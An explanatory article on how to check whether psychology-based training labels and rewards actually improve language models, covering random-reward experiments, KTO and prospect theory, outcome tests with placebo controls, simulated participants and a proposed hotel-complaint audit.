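Shao and colleagues found that Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers, even when the rewards were random. This change can't fully explain the improvement in accuracy, because going from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same.

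In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the training algorithm's limit on how much each update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Updates in random directions could then strengthen whatever the model already tended to do.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this because they think the test was in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did so on problems published later. They also found that much of the gain came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems.

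In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the limit on updates has too small an effect to teach the model anything. They report gains from random rewards in a Llama model too. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of the first training stage, which used mostly web text, and the later one from shortly after the start of the next stage, which used more carefully chosen text. The earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The problems were synthetic, so leaked test questions can't fully explain the gains. In another experiment, they replaced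 the questions with random text. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved. It also warns that almost any reward can look useful on a test that is older than the model.

If a developer had based the rewards on a worthless theory of good mathematical writing, the score might still have risen by 20 points, and the developer would have credited the theory. A control trained on random rewards can expose this mistake, while comparing the trained model with the starting model can't. These experiments used reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong answers, so they don't show that DPO on customer service replies would behave the same way. The risk is similar, however. The hotel model improved about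 as much on complaints for which it had no rule as on mainly procedural ones.

### A training method based on prospect theory

Developers have also used psychology to design the training method itself. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based theirs, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, on prospect theory, which describes how people value uncertain gains and losses. In the theory's standard formula, an outcome z has the value

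v = (z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and v = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

where z₀ is a reference point, such as what the person already has. The 2.25 represents loss aversion. With these numbers, losing $100 feels as bad as gaining about $250 feels good.

KTO needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each answer, with no pairs. It gives an answer the value

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable, and λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

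where r = ln(P/Q) measures how much more likely the new model is than the reference model to write the answer, and z₀ is an estimate of the average r. Training raises the total value. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better.

This success is only weak evidence for prospect theory, because little of the theory remains in the formula. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power of 0.88 with the function σ because the original made training unstable. They also replaced the 2.25 with two weights that the developer chooses. If the weights are equal, a loss counts as much as a gain of the same size, so there is no loss aversion. *SLIME* (2026) describes adjusting the weights for a different purpose, to compensate for data with far more bad examples than good ones.

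The comparisons by Ethayarajh and colleagues support the same conclusion. They defined a family of "human-aware" methods whose formulas share some features with prospect theory, and found that its members did at least as well as two methods outside it. But DPO belongs to the family, and Rafailov and colleagues derived it without using prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a simplified older method that gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every other answer −1. It matched DPO on every model except the largest. They concluded that no member of the family is best everywhere.

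Loss aversion has held up better than many findings, though researchers disagree about its size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, where 1 would mean no loss aversion. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *loss aversion*, correcting for publication bias lowers this to about 1.74. Some other estimates are close to 1. KTO would not need to change even if the lowest estimate were right, because its weights never depended on the size of loss aversion.

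### Measuring the outcome

The fourth check is an outcome test, in which people receive answers from the trained model and the developer measures whether they are better off. The people and the questions should be independent of the theory, unlike in the hotel study, where the raters judged replies by the theory's own categories. A customer who has never heard of justice theory can say whether a reply dealt with the problem. It also helps to measure behaviour, such as whether the customer complains again within a month. The experiment on X met this standard by asking people how they felt about the other party, rather than only checking that the feed contained fewer hostile posts.

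An outcome test needs more people than a test of labels, because each person sees only one answer. Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 with 80% power takes about 390 people in each group, and d = 0.1 takes about 1,570. The developer has to measure possible harms separately, because an invented explanation can satisfy a customer.

Even a very large outcome test can't show why a model did better unless it includes the right control. Nordqvist (2026), in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, reports on a test with about 330,000 customers. The bank compared its usual messages with messages personalised using "digital twins", models that approximate how each customer would respond. The new messages got more responses to two kinds of offer, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI. A third group that received messages personalised without the twins would have helped. For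 the same reason, the outcome test should include the placebo model alongside the model trained on the theory.

### Testing other settings and keeping a comparison group

A successful outcome test in one setting can be misleading if effects vary between settings. The parcel company's rule is right in about three settings out of four, so a single test will probably look encouraging. If the developer picked five settings at random and measured each effect exactly, they would have about a 77% chance of finding at least one where the rule is backwards. The settings should differ in ways that could matter, such as country, language, type of customer and how serious the problem is.

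Five tests can still miss the setting that matters, and customers change. After release, the developer should therefore keep giving a small random share of customers replies from the placebo model, as a comparison group. If the company handles 40,000 complaints a year and assigns 5% of them to the placebo model, it can detect a difference of about d = 0.06 by the end of the year, provided it can measure the outcome for everyone.

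### Simulated participants

These checks take time and money, so developers may want to replace the human participants with language models. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) tried this on 133 findings from the *Journal of Marketing*. They showed the original materials to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which played 19,447 participants matched to the original samples. The simulation reproduced 76% of the 111 main effects and 68% of all the findings.

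Those percentages imply that it reproduced only six or seven of the other 22 findings, which were interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another. Most rules in theory-derived labels, including the hotel rule, take this form.

The simulation was also checked against published results rather than new data from people. In SCORE, only 47% of business papers replicated. If these findings replicated at the same rate, a simulation that agreed with 76% of them would have to be wrong about people in many cases. The model may have seen some of the articles in training, since they came out between January 2023 and May 2024 and the model version dates from June 2024.

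*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* sets out when simulated responses can stand in for human ones. The developer first collects both kinds of response to earlier messages and learns how to convert simulated responses into human ones. The conversion gives the right effect for a new test if two conditions hold. The first, surrogacy, is that a simulated customer's response captures everything about the message that affects the real customer. It fails if real customers get angry about an invented explanation that the simulated ones accept. The second, comparability, is that simulated and human responses are related in the same way in the new test as in the old data.

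On Upworthy's headline tests, the raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the human effect, and the conversion closed the gap. A label designer needs only the direction of an effect, so an underestimate does no harm by itself. But the developer can't confirm that both conditions hold for a new kind of message without asking people.

More personal detail doesn't solve the problem. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a digital twin of each participant from that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 preregistered studies, covering 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers correlated with their humans' at only r = 0.20 on average. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 for one given no personal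 information.

Averages were unreliable too. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error you would expect from surveying only eight to ten people.

The most worrying result for anyone testing a theory is that the twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one. The default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic result was in the model's training data. A language model trained on the research literature may likewise reproduce a published effect that people don't show, and the simulation would then confirm the theory because the theory is well known. For instance, a model trained on textbooks that recommend learning styles could simulate "visual learners" who do better with diagrams, and a tutor trained on labels derived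 from the theory would pass the test.

A developer can look for this problem by running the simulation on findings that have failed large replications. If the simulated participants reproduce those findings as often as ones that held up, they are repeating the literature. Testing them with new study materials also helps. Simulated participants may still be useful for spotting confusing messages or choosing which ideas to test on people, where a mistake does little harm.

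Anyone who uses simulated participants or AI judges relies on advice about prompting, and some of that advice has failed to replicate. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five published findings about prompts on six models, using 750 hand-checked questions, and found almost no significant differences. One of the original studies claimed that adding emotional phrases, such as "This is very important to my career", improved performance by 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the average from that study's own numbers and got 2.6%. In another original study, asking models to think step by step raised accuracy by an average of 36%, but it made no difference on average in the retest. Some of the retested models already did this without being asked, so the original finding may have been true of older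 models. A developer who takes a prompt from a paper should test it on the model they use.

### A study of the hotel labels

The five checks could be combined in one audit of the rule for hotel complaints, which favours explanations for procedural complaints and emotional replies for interactional ones. The audit would begin by asking Ravichandran and Deng for their effect sizes and reanalysing their data. It would also include a preregistered retest in other cities, since both studies behind the hotel rules used only Boston and Honolulu.

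The researchers would then ask former hotel guests to choose between two replies to the same complaint. The replies would be the same length and contain the same facts, but one would be mainly rational and the other mainly emotional. The researchers would need about 620 comparisons for each of the two types of complaint.

Next, they would train four versions of the model. Every version that uses pairs would have the same replies from managers as its preferred answers, so any benefit from writing like a manager would be the same across those versions.

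| Version | Cues in the reply marked as worse |
|---|---|
| Theory | The mix that the rule rejects for that complaint |
| Shuffled | The same mixes, assigned to complaints at random |
| Reversed | The mix that the rule recommends for that complaint |
| No pairs | None, because the model only imitates managers |

Before involving guests, the researchers should check that the versions write differently. Wang and Ge's pairs raised the share of mainly rational replies to procedural complaints by 18.5 percentage points. If such a reply improves satisfaction by d = 0.2, that increase would raise average satisfaction by only about 0.04. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 30 times as many guests as detecting one of 0.2. The researchers would have to strengthen the training until each version usually followed its rule.

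For the outcome test, a program would randomly assign each new complaint to one of the four versions. Staff would correct invented facts before posting the reply and record how many they found. A week later, the hotel would ask the guest to rate its handling of the complaint from 0 to 10, without mentioning fairness, explanations or apologies. The study would need about 390 answers for each combination of version and complaint type, or about 3,100 in total. To measure the effect on later guests' ratings, the researchers would have to assign each hotel a single version, because later guests can read all of a hotel's replies.

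The study should include cheap and expensive hotels in several countries, and the analysis should separate minor complaints from serious ones. After the study, each hotel would keep using the shuffled version to answer a small random share of complaints.

The main comparison is between the theory version and the shuffled version. The researchers should state in advance which results would count against the theory. One would be an advantage with a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.2, even if both versions did much better than the version without pairs. Another would be a win for the reversed version. The theory version might also do better than the shuffled one on procedural complaints and worse on interactional ones. That would suggest that guests prefer explanations whatever the complaint, and the hotels could stop sorting complaints and train the model to explain.
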